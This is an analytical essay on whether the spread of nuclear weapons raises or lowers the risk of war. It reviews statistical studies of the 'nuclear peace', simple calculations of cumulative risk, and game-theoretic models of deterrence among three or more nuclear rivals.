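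In the same issue of the journal, Michael Horowitz studied whether experience with nuclear weapons affects how states respond once a militarized dispute has begun. He found that new nuclear-armed states were more likely to answer a challenge with military action than states that had held the weapons for longer. If that is right, a study that averages over all nuclear-armed states will understate the danger in the early years and overstate it later. His finding also gives some support to Waltz's preference for slow spread. But only ten states have ever become nuclear-armed, which is too few to separate the effect of inexperience with any confidence from that of other events at the time.

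Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo asked whether nuclear weapons change what states get rather than how often they fight. To reduce the selection problem, they first estimated which states were likely to acquire the weapons. They then compared the weapons' effects on disputes and on diplomatic influence, measured by the number of foreign missions a state hosted. Nuclear weapons seemed to bring more influence but to have little effect on disputes. The logic is the same as in Fearon's account of bargaining. If other governments recognize that a state has become stronger, they can offer it more, so it has no greater reason to fight than before.

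### The nuclear peace that was 2.7 million times safer

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested Waltz's claim more directly, using data up to the end of the twentieth century. He compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had them. When both did, the odds of war fell sharply. He interpreted these results together as support for the stability–instability paradox.

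His estimates implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. His data contain 62 wars among those other pairs, or about one for every 7,300 pair-years, so the implied rate for nuclear-armed pairs is one war in about 20 billion pair-years. At that rate, the 36 pairs formed by nine nuclear-armed states would together fight one war about every 550 million years, but India and Pakistan fought at Kargil a year after their nuclear tests.

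Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed Rauchhaus's data and concluded that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. The journal had required Rauchhaus to deposit his data and code, so Bell and Miller could reproduce his published results before looking for the mistake. In a plainer account for the London School of Economics, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed his exaggerated figure to a computational error.

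The underlying difficulty is one that statisticians call separation. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the raw counts from Rauchhaus's data, shown here with the effect of a common correction:

| | Pair-years with war | Pair-years without war | War rate | War rate after adding 0.5 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear-armed | 0 | 805 | 0 | 0.062% |
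| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 | 0.014% | 0.014% |

The zero causes the trouble, in four steps:

1. The computer looks for the value of β that makes the observed data most likely.
2. No nuclear pair fought a war, so the best prediction for such pairs is a probability of exactly zero.
3. The equation can only approach zero as β falls towards minus infinity, so each more negative value fits slightly better than the last and there is no best one.
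4. The program eventually stops at some large negative number, which depends on its settings as much as on history. Since β is on a logarithmic scale, a value of −15 means odds about 3.3 million times smaller.

Rainey (2023), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, shows how arbitrary the stopping point can be. In his example, about American governors and health insurance, running the same program on the same data gave a coefficient of about −20 at the program's default precision and −36 at its maximum precision.

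A rougher check is possible without regression. If nuclear pairs fought wars at the same rate as other pairs of states, one would expect about 0.11 wars in their 805 pair-years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90 per cent. The absence of war is therefore close to what one would expect if nuclear weapons made no difference.

These counts show no war between nuclear-armed states, but they leave out Kargil, which was deadly enough to count as a war and in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Including it would give one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the rate for other pairs. I wouldn't conclude from this that nuclear weapons cause wars, because even at the ordinary rate there is a 10 per cent chance of at least one war in a sample that size. But the finding of no wars is weak, because it depends on how one battle is classified.

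### Whether the correction is any better

Bell and Miller replaced Rauchhaus's method with one devised by the statistician David Firth, which pulls extreme coefficients back to finite values. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half an observation to each of the four counts. This barely changes the count of 454,752 peaceful pair-years, but it raises the count of wars between nuclear pairs from zero to one half. As the last column of the table shows, nuclear pairs then appear about four and a half times as warlike as the rest, even though they fought no wars in the data. Beiser-McGrath, who works from rounded rates, puts the figure at six times.

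His calculation leaves out the controls in Bell and Miller's full analysis, and they reported no significant difference rather than a higher risk. It still shows that the correction can determine the result when wars and nuclear pairs are both rare. Beiser-McGrath prefers an alternative that initially assumes positive and negative effects are equally likely. This prevents the sign from flipping, but with so little evidence the size of the estimate would still depend largely on that assumption. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, had already warned that Firth's method often adds too much information of its own and makes the results look more precise than they are.

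In a later article, Rainey recommends testing whether an effect exists before estimating its size. His preferred test compares how well a model fits the data with the effect and without it. On the raw counts above, the test gives a p-value of about 0.64, so if nuclear weapons had no effect on war, a gap at least this large would still appear about 64% of the time.

Bell and Miller were therefore right to reject the 2.7 million figure. But failing to find an effect in so little data is weak evidence that none exists. Bell and Miller allow that nuclear weapons may still deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

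How strongly this record supports deterrence depends on what these states would have done without nuclear weapons. Zero wars in 805 pair-years would be strong evidence for deterrence, by the usual 5 per cent standard, if nuclear pairs would otherwise have fought at about 27 times the ordinary rate. That rate is easy to believe for India and Pakistan, which fought three wars between 1947 and 1971, and at least plausible for the United States and the Soviet Union, but it is not credible for Britain and Israel. India and Pakistan account for only about a dozen of the 805 pair-years, and the United States and the Soviet Union for at most about fifty. Bell and Miller stress that many nuclear pairs would probably have stayed at peace anyway, for reasons that include the distance between them and the destruction that even a conventional war between great powers would cause.

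### Smaller fights and weaker opponents

Disputes are far more common than wars, so the data should be more informative about them. Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were no more likely than other pairs to fight at low levels, after accounting for how often the same states had clashed before both had the bomb. This counts against the stability–instability paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith, in *Ignore the Paradox*, an essay prompted by the war in Ukraine, call the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy". Their own 2021 study compared nuclear rivals with artificial comparison pairs built from similar states without nuclear weapons, and they remained unconvinced that the paradox holds.

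Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They considered two explanations. A state might feel protected enough by its weapons to attack stronger enemies it had previously feared, or it might acquire wider interests and start disputes with states it had never fought. The pattern fitted the second explanation better. Writing in 2013, they inferred that a nuclear-armed Iran would be unlikely to fight more with Israel, the United States or old enemies such as Iraq, but might start disputes with new adversaries in the Gulf.

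Ten years later, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) challenged this result. Bell and Miller had used every pair of states in the world, including many that have no occasion to fight. They had also pooled the pairs, which makes it easy to mistake a lasting difference between pairs for a change caused by the bomb. For example, the United States has quarrelled with more countries than Switzerland has, and would have done so without nuclear weapons. When Suh used methods that allow for such differences, the emboldening effect became much less robust, while the evidence that nuclear weapons deter held up better.

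Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier results were mixed because researchers had counted only direct fighting. They added a measure of indirect conflict, such as the United States arming Afghan rebels against Soviet troops in the 1980s, and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight in this way. Some of the violence that the paradox predicts may therefore have taken place in third countries, where the older data sets could not record it as fighting between the two rivals. However, the superpowers had interests everywhere and would probably have backed opposite sides in many civil wars even without nuclear weapons.

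Nearly all of these studies also treat the bomb as something a state either has or lacks. Vipin Narang argues that what a nuclear arsenal deters depends heavily on how the state deploys it and plans to use it. Pakistan, unlike China, openly plans to use nuclear weapons against a conventional invasion, so an average effect estimated across the two countries may not be accurate for either.

### What 77 years without nuclear war can prove

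No regression can estimate what makes nuclear war more or less likely, because no nuclear war has occurred since a second state got the bomb in 1949. That absence still puts an upper limit on how large the risk can have been.

Let p be the chance of a nuclear war in any one year. If p is the same every year, and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of getting through 77 years without a war is (1−p)^77. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which so long a run of luck would happen only one time in twenty:

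(1−p)^77 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 0.038

The record is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with any constant yearly risk up to about 3.8 per cent. In such cases, dividing 3 by the number of years gives the approximate upper limit.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3.8% | 5% |

The limit of 3.8 per cent is about the highest yearly risk that the record allows, not an estimate of the risk, and much lower risks fit the record better. But the record does not reliably distinguish a yearly risk of one in a thousand from one in two hundred. Someone who began by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely would now put the chance for next year at 1 in 79, or about 1.3 per cent. Most people would begin with a different assumption, and because there have been no events, the result depends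 heavily on that assumption.

The assumption of a constant risk is false, since 1962 was more dangerous than 1995. The limit therefore applies roughly to the average risk over the whole period and only weakly constrains the risk in any one year. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 30 per cent in 1962 and half a per cent in each of the other 76 years. The world would then have had a 48 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout, so its absence is consistent with a crisis that dangerous. Survivors are also bound to find a reassuring record, because if a nuclear war had killed nearly everyone, nobody would be calculating its frequency.

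For newer rivals the limit is much looser. India and Pakistan have gone 28 years since their 1998 tests without using nuclear weapons, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent a year for that pair. Adding all the other pairs, such as France and Pakistan or Britain and India, lowers the figure, but this assumes that their peaceful years are equally informative about the risk of nuclear use over Kashmir.

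### A world of fifteen or twenty nuclear-armed states

Most of the data in these studies stop in 2000, and they never include more than nine nuclear-armed states at a time. Fifteen such states would form 105 pairs, and twenty would form 190. Any regression-based prediction for such a world assumes that the new pairs will behave like the old ones.

Later nuclear-armed states may well not behave as the early ones did. The early ones were mostly great powers, and several were allies. Later ones might be neighbours with territorial disputes, and there is essentially one past example of that. There is also no past case of three or four mutually hostile nuclear-armed states in one region, so Asal and Beardsley's finding that more nuclear participants meant less war cannot settle what would happen in such a region.

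The data also omit many of the most relevant recent events. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counts only two cases in which the forces of two nuclear-armed states fought each other, Kargil and the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969. It adds two in which a non-nuclear state attacked a nuclear-armed one, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and the Falklands War of 1982. Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991 are arguably a third. More recently, India and Pakistan have fired missiles at each other, Iran has fired hundreds at Israel, and Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia. Adding these events would probably weaken the finding that opponents of nuclear-armed states hold back, but it would not show how much worse the conflicts might have been without nuclear weapons.

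This research barely covers Sagan's main worry. A false alarm or a mishandled warhead enters the data only if it starts a dispute between two states. Even a perfect regression on disputes and wars would therefore provide very little evidence about whether twenty military organizations could keep their weapons safe for a century.

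## How the total risk changes as nuclear-armed states are added

Nobody can observe a world of eighteen nuclear-armed states, but we can calculate how small risks would add up in one. Even a state with no enemies can have a nuclear accident, lose a warhead to thieves or suffer an unauthorized launch, so these risks should increase with the number of nuclear-armed states. Crises and miscalculations about an adversary require two hostile states, so those risks should increase with the number of hostile pairs.

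### Adding up small risks

Suppose each state has a probability p of a serious accident, theft or unauthorized use in any one year. It gets through the year safely with probability 1−p. If the risk is the same every year and one state's luck does not affect another's, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − (1−p)^(nT)

where n is the number of states and T the number of years. For crises, n is the number of pairs. The figures below are invented. They assume a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, for each state or each pair, over 50 years.

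| What is counted | n | Chance of at least one event in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2 | 9.5% |
| Nine states | 9 | 36% |
| Eighteen states | 18 | 59% |
| One pair | 1 | 4.9% |
| Seven hostile pairs | 7 | 30% |
| All pairs of nine states | 36 | 83% |

Eighteen states form 153 pairs, and at the same rate per pair the total risk would be 99.95 per cent. Assuming the same risk for every pair therefore makes the spread of nuclear weapons look very dangerous, even if that risk is small.

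*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses a slightly different formula, 1−exp(−λt), in which λ is the average number of events a year. The two formulas give almost the same answer for small risks. The paper defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, and it leaves out accidents, thefts and terrorist attacks unless they cause such a war. Most of the events in the first three rows would not be nuclear wars by that definition, so the 36 per cent for nine states is not directly comparable with the 30 per cent for seven pairs.

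The two kinds of risk also overlap. A false alarm begins inside one state's armed forces, but it leads to war only if leaders believe it, which is much more likely when they have an enemy who might really be attacking. A radar fault in India during a crisis with Pakistan is more dangerous than the same fault in Britain when there is no crisis.

For accidents and theft, which states acquire nuclear weapons may matter more than how many do, because some states run a higher risk than others. One careless state with a 1 per cent annual risk would add about as much to the total as ten states with a 0.1 per cent annual risk each.

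### Most pairs are not hostile

Of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states, three can be treated as safe for almost any purpose because Britain, France and the United States are allies, and many others have nothing to fight about. In *Technology, Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War*, written around 2016, Acton worked out which nuclear-armed states actually try to deter each other. He found five such pairs, in two triangles. The United States, Russia and China all try to deter one another. In the second triangle, India has a deterrence relationship with both China and Pakistan, who cooperate with each other.

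Counting Britain and France as adversaries of Russia, and North Korea as an adversary of the United States, brings the total to eight pairs. Acton describes deterrence between Russia and China as largely "recessed", meaning that both keep it in the background. Leaving out that pair gives the seven in the table. Acton thinks Israel keeps its weapons as insurance against losing its conventional superiority or its nuclear monopoly in the Middle East, so it is in none of the pairs.

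A new nuclear-armed state therefore adds fewer hostile pairs than the formula N(N−1)/2 suggests. North Korea formed eight new pairs when it became the ninth, but only the one with the United States is plainly hostile. If nine more states each added one hostile pair, the total would rise from seven to sixteen, and the chance of a war in 50 years, at the invented rate, would rise from 30 to 55 per cent. If all nine were enemies of one another, there would be 43 hostile pairs and an 88 per cent chance of war. So nine new nuclear-armed states scattered around the world would be much less dangerous than nine in one region.

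The number of hostile pairs can also change without any new states acquiring nuclear weapons. Acton thought Israel and Pakistan were the most obvious candidates for a new deterrence relationship, though neither seemed at the time to have missiles or aircraft that could reach the other.

Counting only pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons leaves out attacks on states without them. The only nuclear attacks so far, on Japan in 1945, were of this kind, and forecasters who worried about nuclear use in 2022 were mostly thinking of Russia and Ukraine. A supporter of proliferation could argue that arming the weaker state would make such an attack less likely, but in the table this change would appear only as one more dangerous pair.

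### Years that are worse than others

Bunn cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, 1962 alone carried as much risk as about 400 years at the constant 0.1 per cent used above. Bunn also reports that American agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never got that far, and the estimate does not include the likelihood that it would.

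Forecasts for the same period differed widely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper mainly about artificial intelligence, collected several from the autumn of 2022. In early October the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 per cent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. In mid-November the forecasting organization Good Judgment put the chance at 5 per cent. The war had changed in those six weeks, but probably not enough to explain a threefold difference.

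When most of the risk of nuclear war comes from a few weeks of crisis, the number of crises matters more than the number of years without one or the number of nuclear-armed states that stay out of them. A world with eighteen nuclear-armed states and one serious nuclear crisis in a century could be safer than a world with nine such states and five crises.

The risks are not independent either. Baum and colleagues observe that high tension makes wars and some kinds of false alarm more likely, and makes leaders more likely to respond to either with nuclear weapons. All of these risks rose together in October 1962. But a scare in one place may reduce the risk elsewhere by leading other governments to check their own procedures.

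The total risk depends heavily on whether wars between different pairs are independent. If they are, the seven hostile pairs have a 30 per cent chance of at least one war in 50 years. If a shared cause always set off all seven wars in the same year, that chance would fall to 4.9 per cent, the same as for one pair, but seven wars would happen at once. The average number of wars would be about 0.35 in both cases. Real rivalries lie somewhere in between, and one rival's moves can alarm two others, which complicates the estimate further.

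### Wars avoided against risk added

So far the calculation has only costs in it. The benefit Waltz expected, fewer conventional wars, belongs in the same account.

If two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 2 per cent yearly chance of a war that would kill 100,000 people, their expected loss is 2,000 lives a year. If both get the bomb and that chance falls to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss from conventional war falls to 500, a gain of 1,500 lives a year. But if a nuclear war between them would kill 10 million, total expected deaths are higher than before once the added yearly risk of one exceeds 1,500/10,000,000, or 0.015 per cent. In general, the break-even risk is the fall in the yearly chance of conventional war, multiplied by the deaths in such a war and divided by the deaths in a nuclear war.

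All the figures here are invented too:

| Deaths in conventional war | Fall in its yearly chance | Deaths in nuclear war | Added yearly nuclear risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% to 0.5% | 10 million | 0.015% |
| 100,000 | 2% to 1.5% | 10 million | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 2% to 0.5% | 1 million | 0.15% |
| 1 million | 2% to 0.5% | 10 million | 0.15% |
| 50 million | 2% to 0.5% | 500 million | 0.15% |

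A risk of 0.015 per cent a year means one nuclear war in about 6,700 years on average. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 rules out only an average worldwide risk above about 3.8 per cent a year, which is some 250 times higher, so experience can't show whether the risk for a given pair of states is above or below 0.015 per cent.

Models that break a war into steps do a little better. Martin Hellman, an American engineer and cryptographer, estimated the chance of a crisis like the Cuban one ending in full-scale war between Russia and the United States. As Baum and colleagues explain, he multiplied four numbers:

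1. The yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, which he put at 0.06.
2. The chance that an event leads to a crisis, 0.33.
3. The chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, between 0.1 and 0.5.
4. The chance that this use grows into full-scale war, also between 0.1 and 0.5.

The product lies between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. Hellman could draw on history for the first two numbers, though he had only three starting events, but he had no historical evidence for the others. The last row of the table assumes a conventional world war that kills 50 million people and a nuclear one that kills 500 million. Its break-even risk of 0.15 per cent falls inside Hellman's range. With those figures, one could use his model to justify either approval of the bomb's effect on the superpowers' rivalry or horror at it.

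Baum and colleagues declined to give a total probability of nuclear war because they thought an estimate would take considerable guesswork and probably be badly wrong. They compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but experts disagree about how close these came. Patricia Lewis and her co-authors think many came quite close, while Bruno Tertrais thinks none since the Second World War did.

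The account also treats conventional and nuclear war as separate dangers, but a conventional war between nuclear rivals may turn nuclear. In the first row of the table, the yearly chance of a conventional war is still 0.5 per cent. If more than 3 per cent of those wars turned nuclear, that alone would push the added risk above 0.015 per cent. Schram formally models this connection in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*. In his model, a state's conventional forces affect how long a war lasts, and therefore how likely it is to cause an accidental nuclear exchange. He finds that states may need stronger conventional forces for deterrence when they account for this risk, whereas Waltz thought a small army would be enough.

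A count of expected deaths also leaves out what a country loses when nobody dares to defend it. If nuclear weapons had let Iraq keep Kuwait, the count would reflect the deaths avoided by not fighting the Gulf War, but not Kuwait's loss of independence.

### Deliberate and accidental war in formal models

The calculations above hold each state's risk fixed while the number of states grows. Waltz would object that the spread of nuclear weapons changes the risk itself, because a government has more to fear from attacking when others can retaliate. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito (1981) took up this possibility in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, published the same year as Waltz's paper. They separated deliberate from accidental nuclear war and found that the two risks can move in opposite directions as the number of nuclear-armed states rises.

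As a hypothetical example, suppose the world's yearly risk of deliberate nuclear war is 0.4 per cent divided by the number of nuclear-armed states, because each additional nuclear-armed state makes attackers more cautious. Suppose each of these states also adds a fixed risk of accidental war.

| Nuclear-armed states | Deliberate war | Accidental war at 0.01% per state | Total | Total if accidents are 0.001% per state |
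|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200% | 0.020% | 0.220% | 0.202% |
| 6 | 0.067% | 0.060% | 0.127% | 0.073% |
| 9 | 0.044% | 0.090% | 0.134% | 0.053% |
| 18 | 0.022% | 0.180% | 0.202% | 0.040% |

With the higher accident risk, the total risk falls until there are about six nuclear-armed states and then rises, while with the lower accident risk it is still falling at eighteen. Waltz and Sagan could therefore accept the same model and disagree only about how often militaries make mistakes.

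Adding nuclear-armed states makes deliberate war less likely only if potential attackers weigh the consequences and believe that more such states make punishment more likely. A distant new nuclear state that would never retaliate on the victim's behalf does not restrain anyone. The new state must also not be an aggressor itself. The risk of accidental war rises steadily only if new nuclear states are about as careless as the existing ones and their mistakes are mostly unrelated to one another.

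Fifteen years later, in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), the same economists, Brito and Intriligator, warned against relying on such models. To tell whether the total risk of deliberate nuclear war falls as states are added, one must know how much less likely each state becomes to start one. When the number of states rises from two to three, each state's chance must fall by more than a third for the total to fall. From nine to ten, it must fall by more than a tenth. Most models in economics and political science predict only the direction of the change in each state's chance, so they can't be used to work out whether the total rises or falls. Brito and Intriligator thought accident or other inadvertent behaviour would probably matter most anyway, a view close to Sagan's.

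Berkowitz (1985) concluded in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War* that the arguments for a higher risk and for a lower risk are both logical, and that each is probably true some of the time. Another of Intriligator and Brito's models implied that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* found that the model's results rested on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

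### When every state can destroy any other

Long before Waltz wrote about the spread of nuclear weapons, the American political scientist Morton Kaplan imagined its extreme case, which he called the "unit veto" system. It is one of six kinds of international system in his 1957 book *System and Process in International Politics*, along with a balance of power among several states and two versions of a bipolar world. Boulding's review of the book, *Theoretical systems and political realities*, describes the unit veto system as one in which any state, "no matter how small and weak", can destroy any other before being destroyed itself.

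In such a world, size no longer protects a large state, because it cannot disarm small states and they can threaten it without a patron's help. Waltz's claim that a few warheads can deter even a superpower is a partial version of this idea. The present nine nuclear-armed states are not in this position, because 60 North Korean warheads could do terrible damage to the United States but probably could not destroy it, and many pairs of states could hardly reach each other with their weapons.

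The economist Kenneth Boulding noted that states had never lived under a unit veto, but he thought people in the American West had come close when many of them carried Colt revolvers, nicknamed "equalizers". A gunman who draws faster may kill his opponent and survive, so he has a reason to shoot early. States in a unit veto system would have the same reason if their forces were vulnerable to a first strike, whereas second-strike forces could produce a tense standoff.

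Even the standoff requires every government to refrain from attacking, since any one of them can destroy any other. The risk therefore depends heavily on the most reckless government, and adding nuclear-armed states makes it more likely that one of them is reckless. Herman Kahn (1962), the founder of the Hudson Institute, observed in *Some Problems in the Near Future* that states usually need time to mobilize and move their forces, and that this delay works as a safety feature. He thought that without this delay, any quarrel in a world full of nuclear weapons might turn violent.

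In a later article, *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* (1961), Kaplan wrote that his models hold only under stated conditions and at a high level of abstraction, and he did not treat them as forecasts. He explained that suicide and car accident rates can be predicted because individual decisions average out over large numbers of people, whereas among a handful of states one government's decision can change the outcome. This is also a good reason to be cautious about a formula that treats nine governments as identical.

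### Right once or right every time

Michael Krepon complained on Arms Control Wonk that Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is partly a point about probability. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But a prediction that deterrence will fail someday is almost sure to come true at any constant risk, even one so small that the wait would last a million years. The same is true with two nuclear-armed states or nine, so the argument doesn't show how much worse eighteen would be.

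The cumulative chance of a nuclear war does not have to approach certainty if the annual risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and drops by a twentieth every year, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long the weapons existed. Rudolf Avenhaus and his co-authors assumed some form of steady decline in a 1989 model that Baum and colleagues mention. Such a decline would be plausible if states learn, as Waltz believed. It is less plausible given Sagan's finding that American forces repeated many of their risky operations of 1962 in the alert of 1973. Each new nuclear-armed state would also start with its own early, more dangerous years.

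Waltz's defenders can also reply that states without nuclear weapons need luck every year to avoid war too. In the break-even example, the rivals have a 64 per cent chance of at least one conventional war in 50 years without nuclear weapons, compared with 22 per cent after both get them. Under Krepon's standard, a nuclear war counts as a failure for Waltz, but the conventional wars avoided don't count in his favour.

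The correction is fair, but a single nuclear war that killed 10 million people would cancel the benefit of avoiding a hundred wars that each killed 100,000.

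## Deterrence among three or more nuclear rivals

A third nuclear rival can change how the other two behave, and adding up the risks of separate hostile pairs leaves this out. A state with two rivals has to decide how many weapons it needs against both, and it may not know which of them attacked it. It may also gain if they fight each other. These effects can matter even if no single pair becomes more dangerous.

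Such problems stayed fairly small during the Cold War. Six states had nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge points out in her chapter of Narang and Sagan's book that the four besides the United States and the Soviet Union each leaned towards one of the two superpowers for most of the period. Even China, which broke with Moscow in the 1960s, was moving closer to Washington by the early 1970s. She thinks a stable alliance between any two of the United States, Russia and China is very unlikely today, because each would do best to sit out a nuclear war between the other two.

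### How many weapons each state needs

Two rivals can both be satisfied if each wants only as many weapons as the other, since any equal number will do. Three rivals may each want as many as the other two combined. If their arsenals are a, b and c, they want:

a ≥ b + c

b ≥ a + c

c ≥ a + b

Adding the three conditions gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is possible only if all three states have zero weapons. Adding just the first two gives c ≤ 0, so two of the states can both get what they want only if the third has no weapons.

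If three rival states each start with 1,000 warheads and keep building to match the other two combined, each will have 2,000 after one round, 4,000 after two and 8,000 after three. With this aim, a third power would speed up arms races, whereas Deutsch and Singer expected it to slow them by dividing each government's attention.

By SIPRI's estimates of usable stockpiles, the United States would need 5,020 warheads to match Russia and China together, and China would need 8,100 to match the other two. Russia needs 4,320 and already has 4,400, but it would fall short once the United States built up.

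A state that wants only to be able to retaliate needs far fewer. Suppose it wants 100 surviving warheads for each of two rivals, and half its force would survive an attack. It then needs 200/0.5, or 400, and all three states can have 400 at once. For N rivals in all, of which a share s of each force survives, the number is 100(N−1)/s:

| Rivals in all | Half survive | A quarter survives | A tenth survives |
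|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 600 | 1,200 | 3,000 |

The surviving share may be lower if two rivals attack together. If one strike destroys half the force and the other destroys half of what is left, only a quarter survives, and the state needs 800 warheads instead of 400. Its rivals will then want 800 too, so each state will have more warheads to attack with but also more targets to hit. The build-up can stop at 800 as long as the three forces stay equal and each new warhead is a separate target. If the extra warheads go into the same few bases or submarines, they may add little to the number that survive.

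A joint attack would also be hard to arrange. Two states that fired most of their warheads at a third would have few left to deter each other, so each would want the other to do most of the firing. A state has more reason to fear that one rival will take advantage of its war with the other. The 400-warhead force allows for this. If the first war destroys no more than half the force, the state can retaliate against the first rival and still have 100 warheads in reserve.

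### A duel among three people

Game theorists call a duel among three people a truel. Suppose A always hits, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C 50 per cent. They draw lots for the order and take turns until only one is alive. Each may shoot at either opponent or into the air.

A and B shoot at each other, because each is the other's most dangerous opponent. C should shoot into the air until one of them is dead. If C killed A, B would have the next shot at C, and if C killed B, A would not miss. By waiting, C gets the first shot at the survivor. C's chances work out as follows:

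1. Half the time A shoots before B and kills B. C then has one shot at A, with a 50 per cent chance of hitting.
2. The other half of the time B shoots before A. B kills A 80 per cent of the time, and C, shooting first, then beats B with probability 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 56 per cent.
3. If B misses, A kills B, and C again has one shot at A.
4. C's total chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 52 per cent.

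A survives 30 per cent of the time and B only 18 per cent, so the worst shot is the most likely to live.

C loses this advantage by becoming a better shot. If C's accuracy rises from 50 to 90 per cent, A will shoot at C first, and C's chance of surviving falls from 52 to 8 per cent. China's position has changed in a similar way, though the comparison does not extend to its chances of survival. Albessard (2026), in *More Is Not Better*, notes that American planners long treated China as a "lesser-included case", meaning that a force large enough for Moscow would also be large enough for Beijing. They now plan for China as a rival of nearly the same rank as Russia.

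The analogy fails in several ways. The duellists have to fight until one is left, while states can all hold their fire. Unlike a dead duellist, a state with a second-strike force can retaliate. A nuclear war would also harm a state that stayed out of it, through fallout, lost trade and perhaps a colder climate.

Rivals do not always leave the weakest state alone. In the truel, A can kill either opponent with one shot and so picks the more dangerous one, but a nuclear power may be able to disarm only the weaker of its rivals. Both superpowers considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, when China had few weapons or none. The truel explains why a state might welcome a war between its rivals better than it explains which state is safest.

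### Starting a war between two others

If C would gain from a fight between A and B, C might try to start one. Strategists call this a catalytic war. C could, for example, fire a missile at A from a submarine and hope that A blames B.

For this to work, A has to retaliate against B before finding out who fired, and B has to fight back instead of persuading A of its innocence. Second-strike forces make A less likely to rush, because it can wait and still retaliate. Satellites can also detect most missile launches and show where they came from. C's best opportunity would be a crisis in which A already expected B to attack.

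No state is confirmed to have started a nuclear crisis between two others by a disguised attack, but allies have openly drawn great powers into crises. Waltz thought disputes among allies could not drag the superpowers into war. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, objects that Israel and Egypt did drag them into a crisis in 1973 that carried a credible threat of war. Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, Moscow suggested that it might send soldiers, and Washington put its nuclear forces on alert. But the United States also pressed Israel to stop, and the superpowers did not fight. The case supports Cimbala's point that allies can pull the superpowers into a dangerous crisis, but it also supports Waltz's view that they could not pull them into war.

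Narang uses the word "catalytic" differently, for a posture in which a state uses its nuclear weapons to get a third party to intervene or mediate on its behalf. In an essay for *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, a roundtable edited by Sukin and Mukherjee, Do Young Lee writes that Narang thought North Korea initially used this posture towards China. North Korea has since come to rely more on threats of its own, and a 2022 law lets it use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack is near. A state with a catalytic posture wants help rather than a war between two other states, but a patron that intervenes may end up in such a war.

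### When nobody knows who attacked

Suppose a bomb of unknown origin destroys a harbour in one of N nuclear-armed states. The other N−1 are suspects. If investigators suspected them all equally beforehand, and the evidence favours the true culprit 20 to 1 over each of the others, the culprit has a weight of 20 and each of the N−2 innocent suspects has a weight of 1. The probability that investigators should give the true culprit is therefore

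20/(20 + N − 2)

| Nuclear-armed states | Suspects | Probability for the culprit | Probability for all the innocent suspects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 5% |
| 9 | 8 | 74% | 26% |
| 18 | 17 | 56% | 44% |

The same evidence becomes less convincing as the number of suspects grows, although no state has become more aggressive.

In practice a government would not suspect everyone equally. If A was in a crisis with B and thought B 50 times as likely to attack as C, the real culprit, then on the same evidence A would put the probability that C did it at only 20/(20 + 50), or 29 per cent, and the probability that B did it at 71 per cent. The crisis matters much more here than the number of suspects. If A suspected everyone equally, the culprit's probability would still be 56 per cent with eighteen states.

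Waltz's reply, based on his general view of uncertainty, is that not knowing who will be blamed makes every state cautious. A state planning an anonymous attack cannot count on escaping retaliation, and Waltz thought even a small chance of it was enough to deter. The other states also have a reason to guard their weapons well and help find the culprit, since any of them might face retaliation for an attack it did not carry out.

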